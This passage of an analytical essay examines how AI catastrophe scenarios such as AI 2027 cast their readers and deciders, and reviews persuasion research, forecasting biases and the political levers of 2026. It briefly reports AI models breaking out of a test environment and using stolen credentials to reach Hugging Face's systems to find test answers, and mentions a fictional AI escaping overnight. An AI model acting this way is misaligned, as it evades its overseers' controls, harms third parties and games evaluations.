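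DoorDash is the best evidence that the memo had some effect. A tool for old banking software has no obvious connection to food delivery, but the memo described in detail how AI agents would destroy DoorDash's business. One of the company's founders replied publicly to the memo, agreeing that the industry would have to adapt. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by Thursday Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal accusing the memo's writers of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

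A shareholder can act on a scenario by selling as soon as the market opens, while an official who reads *AI 2027* may wait years for a relevant decision. Van Geelen and Shah therefore had little need to invent a heroic investor to show readers how to respond.

### Readers and deciders compared

| Scenario | Intended reader | Deciders | Who chooses at the turning point | What the reader is asked to do |
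|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 2021 | People who study AI risk | None clear; executives, employees and users borderline | Nobody, since the story stops before one | Comment, and write other scenarios |
| Sable story, 2025 | General public | Sable | Sable, during the overnight run | Press governments for a worldwide halt |
| Crisis memo, 2026 | Investors | None clear; companies and insurance regulators borderline | Nobody yet; the US government is still arguing | Check which investments depend on outdated assumptions |

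All three scenarios include their intended readers, but none has them make the decisions. In the forum post, AI safety researchers ask AIs whether they would kill everyone and get confusing, mostly unhelpful answers. One popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly the work of an AI. The general public falls ill in the Sable story, and investors misread the economic data in the crisis memo. The memo also gives stock tickers for some of the companies, which few people besides investors would want.

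The intended readers seem to have influenced the setting of these scenarios more than who makes the decisions. The writers may just as well have chosen settings they knew, since Kokotajlo knew AI safety researchers and van Geelen and Shah knew finance. Either way, writers evidently don't make their readers the decision-makers as a general rule, though they may do so when writing for officials and company insiders.

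That difference may come from the needs of the plot rather than from flattery. A writer who wants a president to sign a treaty asks one person for one large decision, which makes a good climax. Yudkowsky and Soares need huge numbers of people to make small decisions, such as writing a letter, and no single letter would change the ending. To give those people a deciding role, they would have to show a crowd or an electorate forcing a government to act, which is a different story from one about an AI that escapes overnight.

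## Why it persuades people to be cast as the decider, and what it does to their forecasts

Writers could have two reasons to cast the reader as the decider. A president's signature may make a better climax than a thousand letters, and people may respond more strongly to a choice when they picture themselves making it. Psychologists have tested parts of this second idea, mostly on students and mostly with messages about health. No published experiment seems to have compared how officials respond to an AI scenario that leaves the decision to someone like them and one that doesn't. Related research gives only patchy support for making the reader the decider. It also suggests that doing so could distort readers' forecasts, because imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely.

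### Picturing yourself in the story

In the best-known experiment, published in 1982 by the psychologists Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, researchers went door to door with information about cable television. They told some householders about its benefits and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47 per cent of those who imagined having cable later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the rest.

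Few studies of persuasion measure what people go on to pay for, so this is an unusually strong result. But the imagining script also addressed the householder as "you", while the other described what cable would do for subscribers in general, so either the imagining or the form of address could explain the difference. Most AI scenarios don't ask readers to imagine themselves in the story or address them as "you". They describe a President or a committee in the third person, and an official has to make the connection alone.

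In a related experiment, Gregory and other colleagues asked people to imagine being in a car accident. When a supposed consumer group phoned later, these people agreed more strongly with statements about traffic safety than people who had imagined something irrelevant. Imagining a disaster had changed their views on a public question, which is close to what scenario writers hope for. But they had imagined being victims, not being in charge of the roads. If imagining being a victim is enough to persuade people, casting the reader as a cancer patient, as the Sable story briefly does, could work as well as casting the reader as President.

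### "You can still stop this"

Many AI scenarios with a bad ending are close to fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved people towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, which put the typical person who saw one closer to the recommendation than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

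The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. The average effect plausibly lay between 0.31 and 0.55 with such an assurance, and between 0.13 and 0.29 without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of the backfire that some theories predict when a message frightens people without offering a way out. A scenario that ends in disaster and gives its readers nothing to do would probably still persuade some of them.

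Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones, such as exercising. A story meant to get one signature from a president may therefore work better than a book meant to get citizens to keep up the pressure for years. High fear worked about as well as moderate fear in 21 samples that compared them, so a story in which AI kills everyone may persuade no better than one in which it does serious but limited harm.

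"You can still stop this" contains two claims, that you are able to act and that acting will work. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined them separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. In a message about tetanus, for example, the first claim could be that getting the injection is easy, and the second that the vaccine prevents the disease. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they told people that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could do it made no clear difference (0.29 when they were told, 0.31 when they weren't).

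On these figures, a persuasive scenario should show the decision succeeding, whoever makes it. *AI 2027* does this in its slowdown ending, and Plan A does it throughout. Making the reader the decider mostly gives a different assurance, that the reader has the power to act, and Bigsby and Albarracín found no benefit from that. But their comparison is rough. Only one study in their collection varied the two assurances independently, so they were mostly comparing different experiments.

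The subject of the message may matter more than either assurance. About 80 per cent of the messages concerned health. The average effect was 0.06 in the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the category closest to AI policy, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between subjects, so the low figure may partly be chance. Still, a frightening story about AI may not work as well as one about cancer.

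Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, came closest to testing the effect of casting the reader as the decider. They wrote an interactive story about the harms of drinking too much and told students to imagine being its main character. Some students' choices about drinking determined the ending, while the others went through matching stories whose endings they couldn't change. Of the 178 students, 123 met the conditions for the analysis. Control over the ending made students no more confident that they could limit their drinking, and no more determined to try.

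That result counts against the idea that a deciding role is persuasive in itself, but the test was small. With about 60 students in each group, it would probably have missed an effect as modest as the average for fear appeals. The researchers also filled the group that had control before filling the other, instead of assigning students at random. Earlier studies comparing games with ordinary messages had mixed results. In one, a game distracted children from the warning, while in another, a game did more than a brochure to make people want to give up a harmful habit.

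Most of this research also measures what people say they intend to do, rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people then got vaccinated, and the frightening version of its material made no difference.

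### Getting lost in the story

Even if control adds little, a good story may make its readers less critical. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports four experiments with 97, 69, 274 and 258 people. In the first three, participants read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 questions, including one about whether the reader's mind had wandered. More absorbed readers held beliefs more consistent with the story and thought more highly of its sympathetic characters. In one experiment, they also noticed fewer parts of the story that seemed false.

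In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story fell too. This addressed the possibility that people who already agreed with the story found it easier to get absorbed.

Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made little difference to what readers believed. This matters for scenario writers, who rely heavily on labels such as "a scenario, not a prediction". In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo said that some people take *AI 2027* for a confident statement of what will happen, though he thinks most don't. If Green and Brock's result carries over, readers who understand the disclaimer may still believe more of the story than its writers do.

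Readers can get absorbed in a story without having a decision to make. For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 undergraduates read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Students who found the story realistic were more absorbed, as were those with relevant experience, such as knowing about fraternities. An official who has sat through White House crisis meetings might likewise get absorbed in a scene set in one, even if the official in the story only takes notes. That would favour the approach of the forum, investor and public scenarios, which used a setting their readers knew and left the big decisions to others. However, an official may not face the relevant decision for years, and the effect may not last that long. In their review of research on absorption, Green and Appel (2024) say only that stories change people "at least temporarily".

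### From students to officials

In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, 49 per cent of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and ministers might be harder to frighten. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about equally well on college students, schoolchildren and the general public, which suggests that students aren't unusually susceptible to them, but the study had no separate category for officials.

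Politicians seem at least as prone to common decision errors as other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The wording of a risk swayed the politicians strongly, and they were more inclined than other people to keep funding a failing policy because they had already spent money on it. But none of these tasks tested whether a story about a politician would persuade a politician.

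Research on heroes in policy stories has mostly tested members of the general public. In an experiment on climate change by the political scientist Michael Jones, Americans who liked a story's hero were more likely to accept the story's account of the danger. But they may have liked the hero because they agreed with the story, and the story didn't cast them as the hero.

An official's situation also differs from a student's. The student in the drinking experiment answers alone, a few minutes after the story ends, whereas lawyers, lobbyists and other departments all have a chance to undo the story's effect before an official acts. Presidents also already know that they have power. A deciding role might do more for a junior adviser who had never thought that a memo could matter, but nobody seems to have tested that.

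### How detail makes a future seem likelier

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better season record, so the second experiment only partly replicated the first result. Asking students to also explain the imagined event made no difference.

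Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event likely if it comes easily to mind. If so, an event that is hard to picture should seem less likely after people try to imagine it. Cialdini and other colleagues found this in the 1980s with an invented disease. Students who tried to picture vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated their own chance of catching it lower than did students who had only read the description.

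Giving an event a cause can also make it seem more likely. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations.

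The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for both and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. A question about American oil consumption produced a smaller gap. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent fall at 0.22 per cent, and at 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in prices.

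The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. It depends partly on one detail seeming to explain another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. In another group, the question was about two unrelated men, one having had a heart attack and the other being over 55, and only 29 per cent made the error. A good scenario gives a reason for every step, so it is full of details that seem to explain each other.

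Yudkowsky warned in *Burdensome Details* that the fallacy might lead futurists to spin "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". He and Soares later published a detailed future history of their own, the Sable story, and offered only its ending as a prediction.

The Istanbul result has a more charitable reading. Different people answered the two versions, and those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, so their estimate may have been too low rather than the other group's too high. The experiment shows that detail raises estimates, but not that it makes them less accurate. A scenario could improve a forecast by reminding experts of a route they had overlooked.

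Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, had experts work through scenarios for questions such as the future of Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the competing outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent, which is an error whatever happens. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more prone to this than those with one big theory, apparently because they could find something plausible in every story.

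Writers might be affected even more than readers, since they spend months imagining the same events. But the *AI 2027* team's main forecast moved later than the date in its story while the team was still writing, so repeatedly imagining 2027 evidently didn't outweigh every other influence on the forecast.

### Eight likely steps

A scenario with eight steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has only about a 17 per cent chance of happening exactly as written. A reader who judges the story by how believable a typical step seems will think it nearly five times as likely as it is. Small disagreements about the steps also compound into large ones about the whole scenario.

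| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |

The last row comes from *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He gave each of eight developments behind the scenario's darker ending a 5 per cent chance, which he considered generous, and concluded that the chance of that ending was "indistinguishable from zero". For simplicity, he assumed that the developments were independent. They clearly aren't in a story about AI speeding up AI research, because success at one step makes the next easier. If the first step has a 5 per cent chance and each later one has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 1 per cent. That is low, but hundreds of millions of times higher than if the developments were independent.

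A development in the story can also happen later than predicted. Marcus saw little chance that reliable AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and argued that a delay would push back everything that follows. The story's dates would then be wrong, but the ending could still happen.

The arithmetic applies only to the story as written, and the same ending can come about in other ways. If the eight-step story has a 17 per cent chance, and its ending also happens in a quarter of the futures where events depart from the story, the ending has a chance of about 38 per cent. A reader who dismisses the ending because the details are unlikely is also making a mistake.

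### Three ways a reader can distort a forecast

An intended reader could affect a forecast by leading the writer to choose steps the reader can act on. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm because it considered misuse more relevant to policy. In a hypothetical case, a team gives such futures a 25 per cent chance and another future a 30 per cent chance. If the team drops the harmless futures, a reader who spreads their probability proportionally over the rest will put the other future at 40 per cent. The Centre's choice is good evidence that one team selected futures for their usefulness to officials. Writers may also choose a president's decision over a lucky technical result for that reason, but this is an inference, and research on fear appeals suggests they would gain less from it than they might think.

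Writers may also pick dates that feel urgent. Engelbrecht and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning teenagers about bad breath did more to change their smoking than warning them about distant illness, though in their own experiment how soon the harm would come made no difference. The designers of Intelligence Rising sped up AI progress for their players' sake. This is direct evidence of the distortion, though in a game rather than a forecast. Dark Winter's assumed rate of spread also hurried its players, but its designers may have thought it realistic. *AI 2027* kept an early date after its lead author's median had moved, but the explanation on record is convenience, so urgency is only a guess at the motive.

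A writer might also drop events that the reader would find absurd. In 2021, for example, a plot in which a billionaire bought Twitter and upset the politics of the internet might have seemed contrived. The Plan A team moved its auction of galaxies out of the main text to suit readers in Washington, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose an especially slow and comprehensible way for Sable to expand. Both openly made the future look less strange than they thought it might be, but neither change altered who decides. It would be more worrying if writers never put some events on paper because they expected officials to laugh, since those omissions leave no record.

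Marcus describes a subtler effect of writing officials into the story, which is that their agreement makes a technical claim more believable without adding evidence for it. He complains that the *AI 2027* team, instead of explaining how Agent-3 works, wrote that the President and his advisers had seen an early version in a briefing and agreed that AGI was probably imminent. This is a fair point about how the scene reads, although the team did publish separate technical research, part of which Marcus calls thoughtful.

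Most of these choices change what readers see without changing what the writers believe, so a team can publish a story that differs from its honest private forecast. That matters when judging the team as forecasters, but an official who has read only the story will be misled whether or not the private forecast is honest.

### The case for detail

Kokotajlo's main defence of detailed, dated scenarios is that other people can catch their mistakes. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, he describes sessions in which people write for three hours, then spend an hour reading each other's work. At one, the organisers taped the printed scenarios to a wall in order, from the fastest AI progress to the slowest. Two writers could find exactly where their stories diverged and when events would settle the argument. A vague warning that AI may transform society within decades gives critics much less to test. Sun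 adds that publishing dates takes courage, because people will mock the ones that turn out wrong.

He also says that writing year by year makes him notice things he wouldn't otherwise have thought of, such as the struggle over chatbots' opinions in his 2021 story. Tetlock's experts show that imagining details this way is risky, but a forecaster who never does it will also miss things.

Dates chosen for urgency are the easiest part of a scenario to check, because anyone can see whether the predicted event happened by then. Steps chosen to suit the reader are harder to check. If a president makes the crucial decision both in the story and in real life, the forecast looks good, even if a court could have stopped the president and the writer never considered it. Omitted events are harder still, since the text contains no claim about them.

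Kokotajlo hopes that more branches will dispel the illusion of certainty, and has encouraged people to continue *AI 2027* themselves from the point where they disagree. How much this helps depends on where the branches begin. If two endings share the first six of eight steps, and each shared step is 80 per cent likely, the chance that either ending comes true is at most 26 per cent. Both published endings to *AI 2027* begin at the committee's vote, so the second does not correct overconfidence about events before the vote. The Government Office for Science's five futures diverge much earlier, but they come without probabilities, and Tetlock's result suggests that readers may then judge all five too likely.

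A writer could reduce the problem by giving each branch, including one for "something else", a probability, so that the total is 100 per cent. Psychologists have found that people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when a question uses counts instead of probabilities. The writer of the eight-step story could therefore tell an official that, out of 100 possible futures, about 17 follow the story, 21 reach the same ending by another route, and 62 end differently.

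## Voters, courts, workers and other levers that these scenarios give small parts

An official who learns that a scenario has a 17% chance of happening still doesn't know who could bring about a different outcome. Saffron Huang and Jessica Dai think scenarios like *AI 2027* make it harder to see who could. Huang studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, and Dai writes for Reboot, which publishes essays on technology and power.

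### A future that only happens to people

In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation recorded after *AI 2027* came out, Huang and Dai argued that the scenario's team had advertised its forecasting skill and research, then told one very specific story. Readers who had never thought much about AI would take the events as more or less inevitable. The story ran so smoothly that they couldn't tell which parts rested on research, or where someone could have acted differently. They would feel that the future was something that happened to them. And because people act on what they expect, a famous forecast that leaves them hopeless could make the bad outcome more likely.

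The committee vote particularly bothered Huang because it lets "two random people" decide the fate of the universe. She also noticed that the team's hopeful ending relies on "virtuous people winning power struggles". Climate policy, by contrast, aims to get many countries to reduce their emissions together.

Dai pointed out that some forecasts, such as guesses about who would be the next pope, can't affect what they predict. But confident forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home, though Dai conceded that nobody would volunteer that as their reason. Both critics wanted the *AI 2027* team to mark the turning points in its story and say what a government or company could have done at each. They also liked the idea of a version in which readers choose what happens next.

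According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied online that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said policy recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also assumed that there were "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to helping a few powerful people pull strings. On this view, a warning is supposed to make people act, and a bleak ending doesn't imply that they can't. Huang found this reasonable but thought he underrated his influence, and she asked why the team hadn't waited and published everything together. The recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out 15 months after the warning.

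Little evidence supports the claim that such stories discourage people. Huang mentioned one friend in AI safety who found *AI 2027* depressing, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that frightening messages backfire when they offer no way out. The claim that the story hides what people can do is easier to test. In *AI 2027*, voters, marchers and Congress react to events without changing the outcome, and readers can now compare that with how their real counterparts have fared over more than a year and a half.

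### The same gap in academic papers

Academic work on AI catastrophe also contains little about society. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. They found 233 papers and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

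Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, institutions and politics. Most treated AI as an agent that gets steadily more capable by itself. Only one dealt explicitly with the interests and power of the big technology companies. A paper that leaves out these companies also leaves out anyone who might restrain them, for example through a law or a strike.

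Bareis and colleagues also argue that putting a number on a catastrophe makes the writer look like an expert on the future, and that attention to distant dangers takes attention away from present harms. These are criticisms of rhetoric, and the review doesn't measure either effect on readers.

The review only partly supports Huang and Dai. Its researchers collected the papers in September 2024, before *AI 2027* was published, and excluded blogs and books, where most scenarios appear. *AI 2027* also covers chips, spies and company politics at length. Its writers considered Congress and the courts and decided they would be too slow. That forecast could be wrong, but it isn't a failure to think about society.

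### What voters changed

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Five of the measures ban data centres completely, 12 ban some, and three, all in Maine, stop construction for six months. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or need over half a million gallons of water a day.

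Nine of the 40 results have no legal force. The places that voted may also have been unusually hostile to data centres, since people rarely organise a ballot measure unless some of them are angry. But the hostility extends beyond a few towns. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

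A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can try the next county, so a local ban mostly changes where it builds. Enough bans would slow AI development, because training takes so much computing power. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell on fears of slower construction. A headline beside The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* describes refitting old telephone buildings as Nvidia's answer to the backlash. If that is right, public opposition has changed a major chip company's plans, though mainly by leading it to seek a way around that opposition.

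On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be true, because voters who care about AI may have planned to vote Democratic anyway.

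Candidates backed by AI industry money also did badly. The industry's biggest bet of the general election was in South Carolina, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans its campaign groups backed lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes cryptocurrency industry spending and finds that candidates backed by the two industries lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Many Republicans without AI money lost as well, so these results are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for taking it. AI money also came from groups that want tighter rules. By Gage's count, those groups spent $44.4 million and industry-friendly groups spent $27.9 million.

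The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so the election hasn't changed any federal law yet. Hashim expects a federal law within months that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver. President Trump would still have to sign any such bill.

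Companies have started adjusting to the prospect of a law. Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI campaign groups were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them. Hashim says the companies had already begun to soften their opposition to regulation. This change in lobbying may not affect how they train AI.

### State laws, a lawsuit, schools and staff

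California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Several already published such plans, so the law probably changed their legal risk more than their daily work.

The companies' lobbying suggests that a tougher state law would affect them more, since a company has little reason to fight a rule that it expects to make no difference. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI later accepted outside auditing in a voluntary agreement with the White House, so it seems to have objected more to the legal requirement than to the audits.

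In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The case is only a few weeks old, so it is unlikely to have changed what the companies do. If it goes ahead, it could force the companies to hand over internal documents long before any verdict.

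School bans affect AI laboratories less directly. Education Week reported that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. AI companies may lose some young users, but they can comply with the bans without changing how they build their models.

Employees are much closer to the decisions. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them at the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so the employees were not opposing management.

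Two months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios mentions no change at either company in response, but its article came out the same week. A resignation may also have a slower effect by making it harder for the company to recruit.

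### What the insiders did

Some of the clearest changes to what developers did in 2026 came from the executive branch, which has restricted finished models more directly than any ballot measure has. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use parts of it, after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

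OpenAI also restrained itself after an accident, pausing parts of its work on frontier models, Axios reports. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered calls to slow down with the argument Vance had used a year earlier, that America can't pause because China won't.

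On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump at the White House, in a scene that could have come from *AI 2027*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In December, the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though it is still not legally binding. The companies had until the end of that month to hire outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

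### How far the public pushed them

The accord came five weeks before the midterms. Trump's position on AI was already at odds with voters (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). An Associated Press poll in October found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Four days before the signing, Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). His sudden change of mind so close to an election looks like a response to voters.

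But the change may not have been so sudden. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) describes senior officials meeting almost daily for months to work out possible safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in gave them reason to worry regardless of the polls. Trump may not have changed his mind very much either, since an accord under which companies police themselves doesn't change the law.

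The companies had their own reasons to sign. Gold (2026) writes in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that their leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Signing a voluntary accord in September might help a company argue in January that a compulsory one is unnecessary. If so, public pressure did help produce the accord, but mainly because the companies wanted to pre-empt it.

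Data centres are a useful test of whether the White House was following public opinion, because voters' views on them were especially clear. On the day of the accord, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An administration that was simply following public opinion would have opposed it. I think voters probably affected when the White House acted, while the companies had more influence over what it asked of them.

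### The Pope's letter

Kokotajlo marked down the contest entry in which a papal speech leads to global governance. Then, in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to protecting human dignity in the age of AI. According to America Magazine, he asked for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare and criticised a "culture of power".

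Vance, who is Catholic, had read only "bits and pieces" of the letter and some of the coverage, but said that what he had read of it "sounds very profound". He added that moral principles never change but the way people apply them does, which leaves him free to decide what the letter requires of him. He was most pleased that Leo was updating Catholic teaching on just war. A month earlier, Vance had used that teaching to defend the administration's conflict with Iran, which the Pope opposed.

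A pope did make a major statement about AI, and the Vice President did pay attention, but global governance has not followed. The accord that came four months later was voluntary and American. Kokotajlo had doubted the whole sequence, and the papal statement was always the more likely part of it. Suppose a judge had given the statement a 50 per cent chance, and a 1 per cent chance of leading to global governance if it came. The encyclical would then have doubled the entry's chance from 0.5 per cent before May 2026 to 1 per cent afterwards, which is still very low.

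Under the counting rule, the Pope isn't a decider in this story so far, because nothing in the outcome has depended on his encyclical. The encyclical does show that people outside government and the AI companies can get a powerful official, in this case Vance, to discuss AI in public. *AI 2027* achieved roughly the same with him. A limit on AI weapons that Vance supported and defended by citing the encyclical would be better evidence of influence.

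### Two points for a meeting, three for a law

A lever that makes a small difference in many futures can matter more than one that makes a large difference in a few. For example, if a hypothetical crisis meeting happens in 20 per cent of futures, and good advice there raises the chance of a good choice by 10 percentage points, the advice adds 2 points averaged over all futures. A hypothetical law that adds only 5 points, but does so in 60 per cent of futures, adds 3 on average. A scenario writer would still be tempted to choose the meeting, because in a story where it happens, the advice adds twice as much as the law.

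The comparison can change once a campaigner considers the chance of success. Suppose 1 campaign in 10 gets its advice into the meeting, and 1 in 50 gets its law passed.

| | Advice at the meeting | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Share of futures where it matters | 20% | 60% |
| Added chance of a good choice there | 10 points | 5 points |
| Average value if the campaign succeeds | 2 points | 3 points |
| Chance that the campaign succeeds | 10% | 2% |
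| Average value of the campaign | 0.2 points | 0.06 points |

Here the meeting is worth more than three times as much to the campaigner. Much of the case for writing to insiders is that persuading six chief executives and a president's staff takes far fewer conversations than persuading a legislature and the voters who elect it.

Rapid AI progress also favours insiders. If AI improves so fast that the crucial choices come before the law takes effect, the law might matter in only 20 per cent of futures, and its value would drop from 3 points to 1. Secrecy favours insiders too, because voters can't object to a model they have never heard of. For example, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

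The 10 points for good advice may be too many, though. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even a chief executive who listens can change course the following month, whereas companies have to obey a law until somebody repeals it.

A law can also change what happens in the meeting, which the calculation leaves out by treating the two levers as separate. Compulsory audits would give the people there evidence that the company hadn't chosen, and whistleblower protection would make it safer for an engineer to contradict the chief executive. Ngo made a related point about Plan A, arguing that a treaty would be sturdier if it built on domestic laws. Insiders acted fast to suspend Fable 5, but they relied on export-control powers that Congress had given the executive branch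 years before.
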